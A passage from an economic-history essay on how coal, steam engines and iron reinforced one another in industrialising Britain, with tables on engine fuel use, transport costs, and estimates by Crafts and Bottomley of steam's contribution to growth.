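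### How long a delay was possible?

The Act of 1775 extended the patent by about seventeen years, which is the longest delay the extension could have caused directly. Boldrin and Levine's estimate of a sixteen-year delay to high-pressure steam is close to this maximum. For it to be right, someone would have had to develop Murdoch's small carriage into a practical engine almost at once, with the boilers of the 1780s. Trevithick, who eventually did the work, was eleven when the original patent would have expired. Since Cornwall didn't get his pumping engine until twelve years after the extended patent ended, a delay of a few years seems more plausible than sixteen.

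The claim that holds up best is that the extension made power more expensive. From 1783 to 1800, owners who had to buy coal faced royalties that they would not have owed without the Act, and some of them probably kept a Newcomen engine or a water wheel as a result. Rival builders also could not freely improve on the condenser. Boldrin and Levine cite an estimate that Watt's business had already broken even by 1783, which suggests that Parliament gave him more time than he needed.

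But the Act may have brought the engine into use sooner. Boldrin and Levine say the extension could not have encouraged an invention that already existed, but in 1775 Watt still had no full-size engine at work for a customer. Boulton was paying to develop the engine and wanted the longer patent before they went further. Without the Act, the engine of 1776 might have come later. A shorter extension might have been enough to persuade him, but nobody can know how short.

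The claim that Watt delayed the whole Industrial Revolution by a decade or two is much harder to defend. Langlois cites economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann's estimate that national income in 1800 would have been only 0.1 per cent lower without Watt's engine. If income was growing by 1 per cent a year, that is about five weeks of growth. A patent that made the engine more expensive could hardly have reduced national income in 1800 by more than having no Watt engine at all.

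## How did the loop spread beyond the coalfields?

Early steam engines burned so much coal that few owners could afford to run one far from a pit. Steam spread as engineers built engines that needed less fuel and as canals, ships and railways made coal cheaper to carry. Railways also used steam engines and iron rails, which tied the coal, steam and iron industries more closely together.

### From 44 pounds of coal to 2

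In 1769, fifteen Newcomen engines at Newcastle burned an average of 33 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, according to figures in *A treatise on the cornish pumping engine*. Even within this one district, the best engine needed 25 pounds and the worst 58. Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine* (2018) reports that Smeaton later found a Watt engine burned 8.8 pounds, half as much as his own best Newcomen engine. Pounds of coal per horsepower-hour equal 186 divided by an engine's duty in millions of foot-pounds per 94-pound bushel.

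| Date | Engine | Pounds of coal per horsepower-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1727 | Newcomen pumping engine | 44 |
| 1769 | Newcomen pumping engines, Newcastle average | 33 |
| 1772 | Newcomen engine improved by Smeaton | 17.6 |
| Late 1770s | Watt pumping engine | 8.8 |
| Late 1830s | Boulton and Watt pumping engine | 4.7 |
| Late 1830s | Cornish high-pressure pumping engine | 2.1 |
| 1841 | Low-pressure mill engine | 14 |
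| 1841 | Compound mill engine | 5 |
| Early 1860s | Typical ocean steamship | 5 |
| 1881 | Marine engines | 1.8 |
| About 1891 | Marine engines expanding steam in three stages | 1.5 |

The two pumping engines of the late 1830s worked for the East London Waterworks. Its engineer, Thomas Wicksteed, had gone to Cornwall to study the engines there, but his managers doubted the Cornish figures. In 1838 they bought a second-hand Cornish engine for £7,600, on condition that the seller would pay a penalty if its duty fell below 90 million over a year. Wicksteed measured its duty at just under 91 million.

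*The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (Technics History, 2023) gives the steamship figure, and *A Review of Marine Engineering* gives the last two. The series is only roughly consistent. Calculating from the duty of Smeaton's improved engine gives nearly 20 pounds, and the last two figures are based on the power in the cylinder, before friction losses.

### How far from a pit could steam pay?

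In the eighteenth century, carting coal ten miles by road typically doubled the price it sold for at the pithead, according to Shaw-Taylor and You in *The development of the railway network in Britain 1825-1911*. People therefore rarely burned coal more than ten to fifteen miles from a coalfield or navigable water.

From this, we can estimate how far from the pit each engine could be used. Suppose, using invented prices, that coal costs 5 shillings a ton at the pithead and carting it adds sixpence a mile. An owner needs one horsepower day and night for a year. Three horses would cost him £54, a water wheel £22, and an engine £11 before fuel. The engine is cheaper than the horses if its coal costs less than £43 a year, and cheaper than the water wheel if its coal costs less than £11.

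A Watt engine burning 8.8 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour needs about 34 tons a year. Its owner can pay up to 25 shillings a ton before horses become cheaper. That is 20 shillings above the pithead price, enough to cart the coal 40 miles.

| Engine | Coal for one horsepower, tons a year | Beats horses up to | Beats a water wheel up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomen, 1727 | 172 | The pithead | Nowhere |
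| Newcomen, 1769 average | 130 | 3 miles | Nowhere |
| Smeaton, 1772 | 69 | 15 miles | Nowhere |
| Watt, late 1770s | 34 | 40 miles | 3 miles |
| Boulton and Watt, late 1830s | 18 | 85 miles | 14 miles |
| Cornish, late 1830s | 8 | 205 miles | 45 miles |

Counting only fuel costs, each time engineers halved an engine's coal use, they more than doubled the distance from the coalfields at which it was economical to run. The actual gain was a little smaller because more efficient engines cost more to build. In London, a Cornish engine cost £56 per horsepower, compared with perhaps £45 for a Boulton and Watt engine.

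### How an engine turned a mill

A mine pump moves up and down, but most factory machines need a shaft that turns steadily. Some early factory owners, like the Coalbrookdale ironmasters, used a steam engine to pump water for a water wheel. The Roots of Progress' *What if they gave an Industrial Revolution and nobody came?*, a review of Allen's book, quotes his view that they did this partly to get smooth rotary motion from a Newcomen engine.

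In 1781 Watt patented a more direct method, the sun-and-planet gear. A rod hung from the end of the engine's beam, with a "planet" gear fixed to it so that it could not spin. As the rod rose and fell, the planet travelled round a "sun" gear on the main shaft, and its teeth turned the shaft. If the gears were the same size, the shaft turned twice for each full cycle of the piston. Watt also began admitting steam alternately above and below the piston, so that it pushed in both directions, and a heavy flywheel evened out the motion.

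Cotton spinners needed very even motion because a jerk could snap the thread. The Cornish engine was therefore hard for them to copy, since its steam pushed hard at the start of the stroke and weakly at the end. Compound engines reduced the problem by expanding the steam in two cylinders, with some loss of fuel efficiency. The power loom, and the self-acting mule when spinning fine yarn, did not become profitable until power got cheaper around the middle of the nineteenth century.

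### Why water power lasted

*Comparative Costs of Leading British Steam Models in Relation to Water Power* puts the yearly cost of one horsepower at £24 to £25 for engines of Boulton and Watt's type, and at just under £15 for compound engines by the 1840s. Water power, which needed no fuel, remained cheaper than either throughout the century. According to Allen, water and wind supplied most power until about 1830, and steam overtook them between 1830 and 1870.

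Mill owners turned to steam because they ran out of good places for water wheels. *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70* (Bottomley, 2024) reports that an above-average wheel produced 40 horsepower. A wheel that size needed a long drop in the river, which was easiest to find in hills far from customers. By about 1700, people had built on nearly every wheel site within five miles of Birmingham. The port of Ipswich, in Suffolk, had three tide mills and no room for more. In 1841 its seventeen windmills could together produce about 116 horsepower in a good wind. A single flour mill that opened there in 1846 had two steam engines that together produced about 128 horsepower.

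Bottomley also traced steam engines across Suffolk, which had no coal. He found only 16 at work in 1837, but the county's total steam power then doubled every six or seven years until at least 1870. This growth began before high-pressure engines were common in industry. It coincided with cheaper coastal shipping and a new dock at Ipswich, which brought the local price of coal closer to the pithead price. Suffolk was a farming county, so the timing may not apply to Lancashire, but its growth suggests that cheaper transport could bring steam to towns far from the coalfields even without a better engine.

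### Railways and steamships

Railways began at the collieries. Mine owners laid wooden rails from the pit to the nearest river or port, usually for less than ten miles. By the early eighteenth century these waggonways were common in the north-east. Loaded waggons rolled downhill while a man worked the brake, and horses pulled the empty ones back. Iron wheels began to replace wooden ones in the 1750s. The first known cast-iron rails were made at Coalbrookdale in 1767.

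Trevithick's high-pressure engine was small enough to put on wheels. In 1804 his locomotive pulled ten tons of iron and 70 men from the Penydarren ironworks in South Wales, but its weight broke some of the cast-iron rails. George Stephenson was one of the first engineers to switch to wrought-iron rails, which could carry a heavy engine. His eight-mile line at Hetton Colliery in County Durham opened in 1822 and used no horses. The Stockton and Darlington Railway opened in 1825 and carried mostly coal. Britain had about 125 miles of public railway at the end of 1830 and more than 13,000 by the end of 1871.

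A railway company bought iron for its track and engines and coal to run its trains, which made coal cheaper for everyone along the line. *Railways*, a teaching blog (richardjohnbr, 2008), estimates that railways took about 18 per cent of British pig iron between 1844 and 1851, but less than 10 per cent after 1852. It attributes more of the iron industry's growth to the hot blast and exports. However, much of the exported iron also went into railways, and Fremdling (1977) argues that historians too often forget how much British ironmasters gained from railway building abroad.

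richardjohnbr adds that up to 10 per cent of British coal went into making iron for railways. This is probably too high. Britain mined 31.5 million tons of coal in 1831, according to *Transportation Revolution and the English Coal Industry, 1695–1842* (2023). A tenth of even that amount would have allowed nearly 8 tons of coal for each ton of railway iron, more than most ironworks probably needed by the 1840s.

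The economic historian Gary Hawke estimated that moving a ton of goods one mile cost about 2.3 pence by canal and 1.2 pence by rail. Shaw-Taylor and You warn that his canal figure is based on only two canals, both unusually difficult to build and run, so rail may have saved less over canals than his estimates suggest. The late-1830s Boulton and Watt engine in the example above was cheaper than a water wheel up to 14 miles from the pit when its coal came by road. At Hawke's rates, that distance would rise to 37 miles by canal and 71 miles by rail.

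Railways contributed only the last part of a long fall in transport costs. Bogart finds in *The Transport Revolution in Industrializing Britain* that real freight charges fell by 95 per cent between 1700 and 1870. Ships also kept much of the coal trade, and trains still brought barely 30 per cent of London's coal in the early 1860s.

Trains made the most difference in inland valleys. Canals limited how much coal South Wales could sell until a railway linked Merthyr Tydfil to the port of Cardiff in 1840–41. Cardiff shipped about 166,000 tons of coal in 1840, 750,000 in 1851 and 3.8 million in 1874. Much of the later coal came from the Rhondda valley, which the line reached in 1855. Rhondda coal was especially good for steam engines.

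Steamships burned some of this coal. A ship has to carry its own fuel, so a more efficient engine leaves more room for cargo. A ship using 1,000 horsepower on a 20-day voyage would burn about 1,070 tons of coal at 5 pounds per horsepower-hour, but only about 390 tons at the 1881 rate of about 1.8 pounds. Steamships took over cargo routes to the eastern Mediterranean by 1865, the Atlantic routes in the 1870s and the trade with Asia in the 1880s.

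### Jevons: why saving coal used more of it

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons asked how long Britain's cheap coal would last. Contrary to many people's hopes, he thought better engines would shorten that time, because an engine that needs less coal makes power cheaper, and people then find more uses for it. He pointed out that Savery's engine had consumed almost no coal in total because it was too wasteful for people to use. He also cited Scottish ironworks, which by 1863 were using ten times as much coal as before the hot blast. Since each ton of iron now took less than a third as much coal, they must have been making more than thirty times as much iron.

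Whether total coal use rises depends on two quantities. Let *f* be the share of fuel in the cost of power, and *e* the percentage by which people use more power when it becomes 1 per cent cheaper. If engines need 1 per cent less coal per horsepower-hour, power becomes *f* per cent cheaper and people use *e* × *f* per cent more of it. Total coal use therefore changes by about:

(*e* × *f* − 1) per cent

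If fuel makes up 60 per cent of the cost of power, total coal use rises only when *e* is greater than about 1.7. Jevons's argument therefore fails for a mine pump, because the amount of pumping needed depends on how much water enters the mine. The argument works much better for ships and factories, where cheaper power can make new trades possible.

The national totals fit his prediction. Bottomley estimates that Britain and Ireland had about 3.3 million horsepower of stationary steam engines in 1870. England had about 40,000 in 1800, or perhaps 60,000 by the later way of measuring power. Even if the average engine in 1870 needed only a tenth as much coal per horsepower as in 1800, which exaggerates the improvement, stationary engines would have burned about five times as much coal in total. But this does not prove that efficiency caused the increase, because population and foreign trade also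 grew.

### When efficient engines strengthened the loop

A more efficient engine strengthened the loop when it brought in new users. A mill owner far from a coalfield who replaced his water wheel with an engine became a customer for coal and iron. But an owner who was only upgrading from a less efficient engine bought less coal, and the next fall in its price mattered less to him.

Prices from 1841 show how large this second effect was. Benjamin Hick, a Lancashire engine builder, sold both low-pressure and compound engines of 50 horsepower. The table gives the yearly cost of one horsepower in a mill working 3,800 hours a year, excluding wages and repairs. The first coal price is the invented pithead price used above, and the second is roughly the average in French manufacturing districts in the 1830s.

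| Price of coal per ton | Engine | Coal | Engine and boiler | Total | Coal's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5s. | Low-pressure | £5.94 | £3.91 | £9.85 | 60 per cent |
| 5s. | Compound | £2.12 | £4.78 | £6.90 | 31 per cent |
| 36s. | Low-pressure | £42.75 | £3.91 | £46.66 | 92 per cent |
| 36s. | Compound | £15.27 | £4.78 | £20.05 | 76 per cent |

Coal's share of the total cost of power is also the elasticity of the shortcut from coal to engine, meaning the percentage by which power gets cheaper when coal gets 1 per cent cheaper. With coal at 5 shillings a ton, a 10 per cent fall in its price made low-pressure power 6 per cent cheaper, but compound power only 3 per cent cheaper. The compound engine therefore halved the strength of the shortcut near a pit. The price of the engine itself now mattered more, so the mill owner gained more from cheaper iron and better machine tools.

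### Britain, France and Belgium

The compound engine cut the cost of power by more than half at French coal prices. Humphrey Edwards, a former partner of Arthur Woolf, took Woolf's compound engine to France in the 1810s, and about 300 were at work there by 1824. It became the standard French factory engine, while most British mills kept low-pressure engines until the late 1840s. In 1841 an engineer told a parliamentary committee that English engines were getting a bad reputation in France and Belgium because they burned so much coal.

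The British engineer John Farey complained of a "state of apathy as to consumption of fuel" in the northern factory districts. In 1838 another engineer, G. H. Palmer, argued that the fuel efficiency reported for Cornish steam engines must be wrong because it exceeded what the laws of nature allowed.

Coal prices explain part of the British delay. At Hick's prices, an owner buying a new 50-horsepower engine should have chosen a compound if coal cost more than about 1 shilling a ton, which it did almost everywhere. But an owner who already had a low-pressure engine gained by scrapping it only if coal cost more than about 6 shillings a ton. Mills close to a pit could therefore sensibly keep their old engines, but by 1841 they had little reason to order more like them. The economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann's figures make the mills' choice look more reasonable. He calculated that in about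 1835 even a new high-pressure engine paid only if coal cost more than 12 shillings a ton, but he probably assumed far too high a price for the boiler.

French factories had more efficient engines, but France had much less steam power in total. In 1831 Britain mined nearly five times as much coal as the United States, Germany, France and Belgium combined. Belgium, which had the largest coal industry on the Continent, had the most Newcomen engines after Britain.

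French ironmasters also found coke harder to use profitably. Coal cost about three quarters more in France than in England, while charcoal cost less than half as much. In the 1780s the French state helped to pay for a modern coke ironworks at Le Creusot, with the Wilkinson brothers as advisers. The works could not make iron cheaply, and its managers gave up coke smelting for decades. New owners succeeded with coke in the 1830s, when charcoal was more expensive and furnaces needed less fuel.

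According to Allen, the improved British machines spread across the Continent mainly between 1850 and 1873. During that period, factories there replaced most of their older methods and began to compete with British factories on equal terms.

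## How long did the loop take to change the economy?

Newcomen's engine was draining mines by 1712, but more than a century passed before steam made much difference to the average British worker's output. The best estimates put steam's largest effect between 1850 and 1870. Coal use began to grow faster in the second half of the eighteenth century, although a growing population accounts for much of that.

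### Did coal use speed up?

Coal supplied England and Wales with 84,000 terajoules of energy a year in 1700–9, 140,810 in 1750–9, 408,680 in 1800–9 and 1,689,100 in 1850–9, according to Wrigley's table on VoxEU. One terajoule is roughly the heat from 35 tons of coal.

If coal use grows at a steady rate from A to B over n years, it doubles every:

n × ln 2 / ln(B/A) years

For the first half of the eighteenth century, that is 50 × 0.693 / 0.517, or about 67 years. The table below shows the same calculation for the other periods and for coal use per head.

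| Period | Coal use doubled every | Population growth a year | Coal use per head doubled every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1561–70 to 1700–9 | 39 years | 0.4 per cent | 48 years |
| 1700–9 to 1750–9 | 67 years | 0.4 per cent | About 100 years |
| 1750–9 to 1800–9 | 33 years | 0.9 per cent | 56 years |
| 1800–9 to 1850–9 | 24 years | 1.3 per cent | 45 years |

The population figures are approximate. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) gives population growth rates up to 1820, and its labour force growth rate is used in place of population growth after that. The rate before 1700 comes from working backwards to Wrigley's total of 3.0 million people in England in 1561.

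Coal use doubled every 35 to 45 years between the 1560s and 1700, before anyone had a steam engine. It grew most slowly in the first half of the eighteenth century, with a doubling time of 67 years, just as Newcomen's engine was spreading through the coalfields. The doubling time later fell to 33 years and then 24. Measured from 1700, coal use clearly accelerated, but that starting point is misleading because it leaves out the faster growth before it.

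Wrigley writes that coal use per head rose at a "remarkably uniform rate" for three centuries, roughly doubling every fifty years. The table supports this, apart from the slow growth after 1700. Coal use per head grew only slightly faster between 1800 and 1850 than it had before the steam engine.

Population growth explains about half of the acceleration in coal use after 1700. Coal use grew by 1.0 per cent a year in the first half of the eighteenth century and by 2.9 per cent a year in the first half of the nineteenth. Over the same period, population growth rose by about 0.9 percentage points. Most of the remaining acceleration came from coal use per head returning to its earlier pace of growth.

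Engines may still have made a difference to coal. Keeping up the old rate of growth became harder as the total grew. Yearly coal use rose by more than sixteen times as much between 1800–9 and 1850–9 as it had between the 1560s and 1700–9, and miners had already taken much of the coal near the surface. Without engines, growth per head might have slowed instead of recovering.

Population growth was also partly a result of economic change. Crafts cites estimates that before the Industrial Revolution, the population could grow by a little under 0.5 per cent a year without lowering real wages. Between 1770 and 1820 it grew by 1.13 per cent a year. He calculates that in earlier times this growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter, but they rose by 12 per cent. By 1820 the economy could support faster population growth, but steam need not have been the reason, since most cotton mills had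 started out on water power.

### How to measure what an invention adds

Coal use is a poor measure of income because a ton of coal might heat a house or drive a mill. Economists have used two main methods to estimate how much an invention added to national income.

The first is the social saving, the extra cost of doing the same work with the next best technology, as a share of national income. Suppose, with invented numbers, that steam engines supply 10,000 horsepower at £20 per horsepower a year, and water wheels could supply it at £30. Replacing the engines would cost an extra £100,000 a year. If national income is £100 million, the social saving is 0.1 per cent.

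This usually overstates the loss. At £30 some owners would have used less power, and they would have lost less by giving up work that was barely worth doing than by paying the higher price to continue it. The economist Robert Fogel made the method famous by estimating that the United States could have replaced its railways in 1890 at a cost of about 5 per cent of national income. Hawke later estimated that railways in England and Wales produced a social saving of £9.7 million in 1850, which was 1.9 per cent of Britain's national income of £523 million.

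The second method, growth accounting, divides up the growth in output per worker. Workers produce more if they have more machines and other capital, or if the economy gets more from the same labour and capital. The second part is growth in total factor productivity. For a single technology, the calculation is:

contribution = (its capital's share of income × growth in that capital per worker) + (its share of output × growth in its own productivity)

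*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004) applied this method to steam. Between 1850 and 1870, income from stationary engines made up 1.2 per cent of national income, and horsepower per worker grew by 5.2 per cent a year. Multiplying the two gives about 0.06 percentage points of growth a year. By 1870, cheaper steam power was also saving the country 1.2 per cent of national income compared with 1850. Spread over twenty years, that adds 0.06 points a year, for a total of 0.12.

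Growth accounting and the social saving method treat capital differently, as Crafts (2002) explains in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*. Fogel counted only the saving in cost, because he argued that investors in railways could have earned a normal profit elsewhere. Growth accounting also counts the capital, so it tends to give a larger estimate. It measures how much growth came through steam, while the social saving estimates how much the country would have lost without it.

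### Steam's contribution, period by period

According to Bottomley, von Tunzelmann estimated that replacing every stationary steam engine in Britain in 1800 with water and wind power would have cost 0.2 per cent of national income. The economy was then growing by about 1.2 per cent a year, so all the engines together were worth about two months of growth. Von Tunzelmann considered this an upper limit, because it left out the costs of smoke and industrial accidents. He relied on an early count that missed many engines, but doubling his figure would give only 0.4 per cent.

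Crafts's estimates cover a longer period and include transport. The table shows how many percentage points each use of steam added to annual growth in output per worker.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | | | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | | | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | Negligible | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
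| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Output per worker grew slowly, by 0.43 per cent a year from 1770 to 1800 and 0.31 per cent from 1800 to 1830. Steam accounted for only about 2 per cent of that growth in the first period and 6 per cent in the second. Its share rose to nearly a fifth between 1830 and 1850, mostly because companies were building railways.

Steam contributed little to the economy at first because there were so few engines. Between 1760 and 1800, the price of steam power fell 2.8 per cent a year after inflation. But income from engines was only about a thousandth of national income, so even this rapid improvement hardly affected the national average. In 1830, engines still made up only about 1.5 per cent of the country's capital.

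Prices help explain why owners didn't install more engines. The first figure below is for a Newcomen engine at a mine, and the rest are for a textile mill in a district with cheap coal. All of them include the cost of the engine, coal and labour.

| Year | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
|---|---|
| 1760 | £33.50 |
| 1800 | £20.40 |
| 1830 | £20.40 |
| 1850 | £13.40 |
| 1870 | £8.00 |

The cost of steam power didn't fall between 1800 and 1830, while most other prices did. Cornish engineers were improving their engines at the time, but those engines supplied only 5 to 10 per cent of total horsepower. The large savings for mills came after about 1840, when better boilers made high-pressure steam practical for them.

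Crafts estimates that steam had its major effect on productivity about 80 years after Watt's engine, and that the effect peaked after about a century. The loop started before Watt, and counting from Newcomen's engine of 1712, the period of greatest effect took nearly 140 years to begin. Electricity took about 40 years from the first commercial power stations to its main effect on American growth.

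Steam's peak contribution was also modest compared with that of information technology. Between 1974 and 1990, computers, software and telecommunications equipment added 0.68 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker in American business outside farming. The American price figures adjust for improvements in quality, which Crafts thinks raises the estimate by somewhat less than 0.2 points. Even without that increase, the contribution is larger than steam's ever was.

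### What the estimates leave out

Crafts did not try to measure spillovers, the benefits of a technology that go to people who don't pay for them. He thinks they were very small before 1850. Canals had allowed Birmingham and Manchester to grow into industrial cities before the railways came, and inventors had designed the main textile machines for power sources other than steam.

Steam's spillovers were probably larger later. The Corliss engine, which arrived in Britain in 1861, had better valves that saved fuel and gave smoother power, which made larger factories practical. Steamships let countries specialise more in what they produced best. Counting these benefits would raise steam's total contribution, but mostly after 1850, so the long delay would remain.

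Growth accounting also leaves some of the gains from the coal, steam and iron loop out of steam's contribution. If an engine drains a mine and cheaper coal then helps an ironmaster, growth accounting credits some of the gain to the iron industry instead. In the 2002 paper, Crafts made a broader calculation covering iron, railways, canals, ships, cotton and wool. Together these industries contributed 0.46 percentage points of the 0.78 per cent annual growth in output per worker between 1780 and 1860.

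That figure is too high for the loop itself, even though it leaves out coal mining, because it includes all the improvements in cotton spinning, many of which had nothing to do with steam. But it shows that a few fast-changing industries can account for most of the growth in this period, even though steam engines alone cannot.

Antràs and Voth (2000) checked the slow growth by estimating productivity from wages and other incomes instead of from quantities produced. They also found that productivity barely grew between 1770 and 1800, but they rejected the idea that the arrival of steam explains the slow growth. The disagreement is more about the rest of the economy than about steam, because a technology that added 0.01 or 0.02 percentage points a year could not have had much effect on the total either way.

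### Two-fifths of growth, or almost nothing?

Allen, citing Crafts, writes that steam accounted for two-fifths of the growth in British labour productivity between 1850 and 1870. Other summaries of Crafts's paper put steam's contribution at less than a tenth of a percentage point. Both figures can be traced to Crafts's tables.

The page Allen cites gives a contribution of 0.41 for those years. This is 0.41 percentage points a year, not 41 per cent of growth, so it has to be divided by the growth in output per worker. Crafts's paper gives growth of 2.4 per cent a year in national output from 1831 to 1873, and its figures imply that the labour force grew by 1.25 per cent. Output per worker therefore grew by about 1.15 per cent a year, and steam's share was:

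0.41 / 1.15 ≈ 36 per cent

Allen's two-fifths is thus roughly right, but the share depends heavily on the figure used for growth in output per worker. In the newer data that Crafts used in 2020, output per worker grew by only 0.6 per cent a year in the 1850s. If that rate had lasted until 1870, steam's share would have been about two-thirds.

The very small figures cover less of the steam economy. All of the following are contributions for 1850 to 1870, in percentage points a year:

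| What the estimate includes | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Cheaper power from stationary engines | 0.06 |
| The above, plus the growing number of stationary engines | 0.12 |
| The above, plus railways | 0.38 |
| The above, plus steamships | 0.41 |

Bottomley quotes the first figure because his subject is stationary engines. The third is the total Crafts gave in the 2003 working-paper version, *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, before he added steamships.

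Railways therefore provided nearly two thirds of steam's contribution at its peak. The method counts all railway capital, including track and stations, as steam technology, which makes sense here because railways were part of the loop. In factories and mines alone, steam contributed 0.12, only about a tenth of growth in output per worker.

### The engines that inspectors missed

Crafts took his horsepower figures from Kanefsky and others, who relied partly on the Factory Returns, reports that government inspectors compiled from time to time between 1838 and 1870. Bottomley argues that the returns omitted so many engines that economists have seriously underestimated steam power.

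The Returns existed mainly to help enforce the laws on factory work, and secondarily to count engines. Until 1860 they covered only textile mills. The 1870 Return covered much more of manufacturing but left out flour mills, mines, waterworks and many small workshops. Only eight English counties submitted full figures.

Even those figures could be wrong. The 1870 Return lists 15 metal foundries in Suffolk, employing 167 men. But for Ipswich, which is in Suffolk, it lists four foundries with 1,523 men. Inspectors also counted only 630 silk workers in the county, while the 1871 census counted 1,708.

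Bottomley made his own list of Suffolk's stationary engines from engine makers' records, newspapers, tax records and trade directories. The 1850 Return had recorded three engines, with 17 horsepower between them. He found 66, with 697 horsepower. For 1870 he could compare the same industries directly:

| Suffolk steam power in use, 1870 | Factory Return | Bottomley |
|---|---|---|
| Industries the Return covered | 1,792 horsepower | 3,643 horsepower |
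| Flour mills, drainage and other work | Not covered | 1,543 horsepower |
| Total | 1,792 horsepower | 5,186 horsepower |

To estimate a national figure, he assumed that inspectors had missed steam power at the same rate everywhere. The Return recorded 976,802 horsepower of steam in use in manufacturing, so the corrected figure is:

976,802 × 3,643 / 1,792 ≈ 1.99 million

Adding mines, flour mills and other users gives 2.44 million horsepower, compared with the 1.67 million that Crafts used. Bottomley's larger figure of 3.3 million is what the engines could produce at full capacity, and is 60 per cent higher than Kanefsky's equivalent.

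The national correction is weakest in extrapolating from Suffolk to the whole country. Suffolk had less than 0.2 per cent of the steam power in the Return, and much of what the inspectors missed there was in machinery works and fertiliser plants. Lancashire and Yorkshire had large textile mills, which inspectors had been visiting since the 1830s and were less likely to overlook. If inspectors missed a smaller share of the power in those counties, the national correction is too large.

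Bottomley has good reasons to think the error could also go the other way. Suffolk's inspector was unusually diligent, and the county's figures were supposed to be complete. Bottomley's list is also cautious. Where he did not know an engine's power and could not estimate it, he assumed 8 horsepower, and very few engines of known power were smaller. He left out portable engines, which farmers and builders moved from job to job. Based on American farms, he very roughly estimates that British farms alone had 560,000 horsepower of steam.

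Under Crafts's method, adding 46 per cent to the 1870 horsepower to account for these extra engines raises the contribution of stationary engines between 1850 and 1870 from 0.12 to about 0.18 percentage points a year. If all the missing power had arrived after 1850, the contribution would be about 0.21, because steam power would also have grown faster. The total for steam would therefore be 0.47 to 0.50 instead of 0.41. This significant increase makes the late peak higher but does not move it earlier.

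The figures for the eighteenth century are more reliable, because they come from Kanefsky's list of individual engines and not from the Returns. The 1830 figure is less certain, but even if Britain had twice as much steam power that year as Kanefsky estimated, steam's contribution from 1800 to 1830 would rise only from 0.02 to about 0.05 points a year.

### Work that only steam could do

Bottomley also objects to the social saving method itself, which assumes that something else could always have done the work at a higher price. He argues that in some places nothing else could have done it.

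London's sewers are Bottomley's best example. By 1875, four pumping stations were lifting the city's sewage with steam engines totaling 2,528 horsepower. Replacing them would have taken more than sixty good water wheels of 40 horsepower each. The wheels would have had to be on small tributaries of the Thames, and he doubts that those streams had even one suitable site. The city's water companies used another 10,566 horsepower of steam to supply fresh water.

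Small towns had the same problem. In 1858 an adviser told Bury St Edmunds, a market town in Suffolk, that raising its water supply by water power was "utterly impossible" because the river did not fall far enough. The next year the town installed a steam engine of only about 8 horsepower. Horses might have managed that job, but in 1867 the town needed about 20 horsepower to pump away its sewage, and attempts elsewhere to raise water with more than 16 horses had failed.

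Figures for national income and output per worker also leave out much of what these pumps achieved, because they don't include the value of longer lives. Average life expectancy rose from 41 years in the 1840s to 50.5 in the 1900s. Bottomley cites an estimate by the economic historian Jonathan Chapman that spending on infrastructure such as sewers and clean water explains up to 60 per cent of the fall in urban death rates between 1861 and 1900.

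Steam also let factories cluster. By 1870 the Ipswich engineering firm Ransomes had four engines with a total of 500 horsepower, and a fertiliser plant on the same street had another 193. Together this was far more power than water wheels could have supplied in one place.

These examples are strong evidence that social savings understate steam's importance in the later nineteenth century. Nearly all of them date from after 1850, so they are much weaker evidence for the period before 1830. The closest early equivalent is a coal mine too wet to drain with horse power.

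Bottomley accepts that widespread steam power in 1850 and 1870 does not prove that steam caused the Industrial Revolution of 1760 to 1830. His strongest evidence that steam began to matter in manufacturing before 1850 is the rapid growth of steam power in Suffolk after 1837. If other counties followed the same pattern, steam began to matter in about 1840, which is still nearly 130 years after Newcomen's engine.

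## How strong was the loop, and what if a link had been missing?

Steam's late effect on growth suggests that the coal, steam and iron loop was weak at first. Prices measure the loop more directly than growth figures do. They imply that when coal became cheaper, one pass around the loop lowered its price further by only about 5 to 12 per cent of the original fall. Historians disagree widely about the separate question of how badly Britain would have done without coal, or without steam engines in its mines.

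### How much of a saving came back

Each link's elasticity is roughly the share of an input in a product's cost, so the strength of the whole loop depends on four shares:

- *a*, the share of steam power in the cost of coal
- *b*, the share of coal in the cost of iron
- *c*, the share of iron in the cost of steam power
- *d*, the share of coal in the cost of steam power

Suppose a better way of cutting coal makes it 1 per cent cheaper, and competition forces sellers to pass on the saving. Iron becomes *b* per cent cheaper. Steam power becomes *d* per cent cheaper because of its fuel, and another *bc* per cent cheaper because of the iron in the engine. Cheaper power then takes a further *a*(*d* + *bc*) per cent off the price of coal. This is the loop strength, and after many circuits the first saving has been multiplied by:

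1 / (1 − *a*(*d* + *bc*))

With the invented shares *a* = 0.1, *b* = 0.3, *c* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.5, the loop strength is 0.056 and the multiplier is only 1.06.

Some of these numbers can be replaced with estimates from real accounts, which Clark and Jacks collected in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1740-1869*, a working-paper version of their study. Coal for pumping and for the miners' own fires made up 7.1 per cent of the cost of running a mine in the north-east between 1740 and 1799, 7.8 per cent between 1800 and 1830, and 3.7 per cent in a British estimate of 1871. Because these figures include the coal for miners' fires, they are upper limits on *a* × *d*, the strength of the shortcut from coal to engine. The shortcut therefore returned at most 4 to 8 per cent of a saving.

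At Hick's 1841 prices, coal near a pit made up 60 per cent of the cost of low-pressure power and 31 per cent of the cost of compound power. Dividing by these shares gives a value for *a* of about 0.12 or 0.13.

Coal's share of the cost of iron fell over time. It was perhaps 0.7 in the early coke furnaces, if coke's share was as large as charcoal's had been. In about 1850 a ton of Scottish pig iron sold for a little over £2 and took about 2½ tons of coal. At 5 shillings a ton (an invented price), the share, *b*, would be about 0.3. Otojanov and Fouquet's *Factor prices and induced technical change in the Industrial Revolution* repeats Allen's figures for the cost of energy per ton of pig iron, which fell from £17.50 in 1709 to £3.56 in 1850, in 1755 prices. But £17.50 is more than twice the total Darby spent on a ton, so we can't work out a share from these figures.

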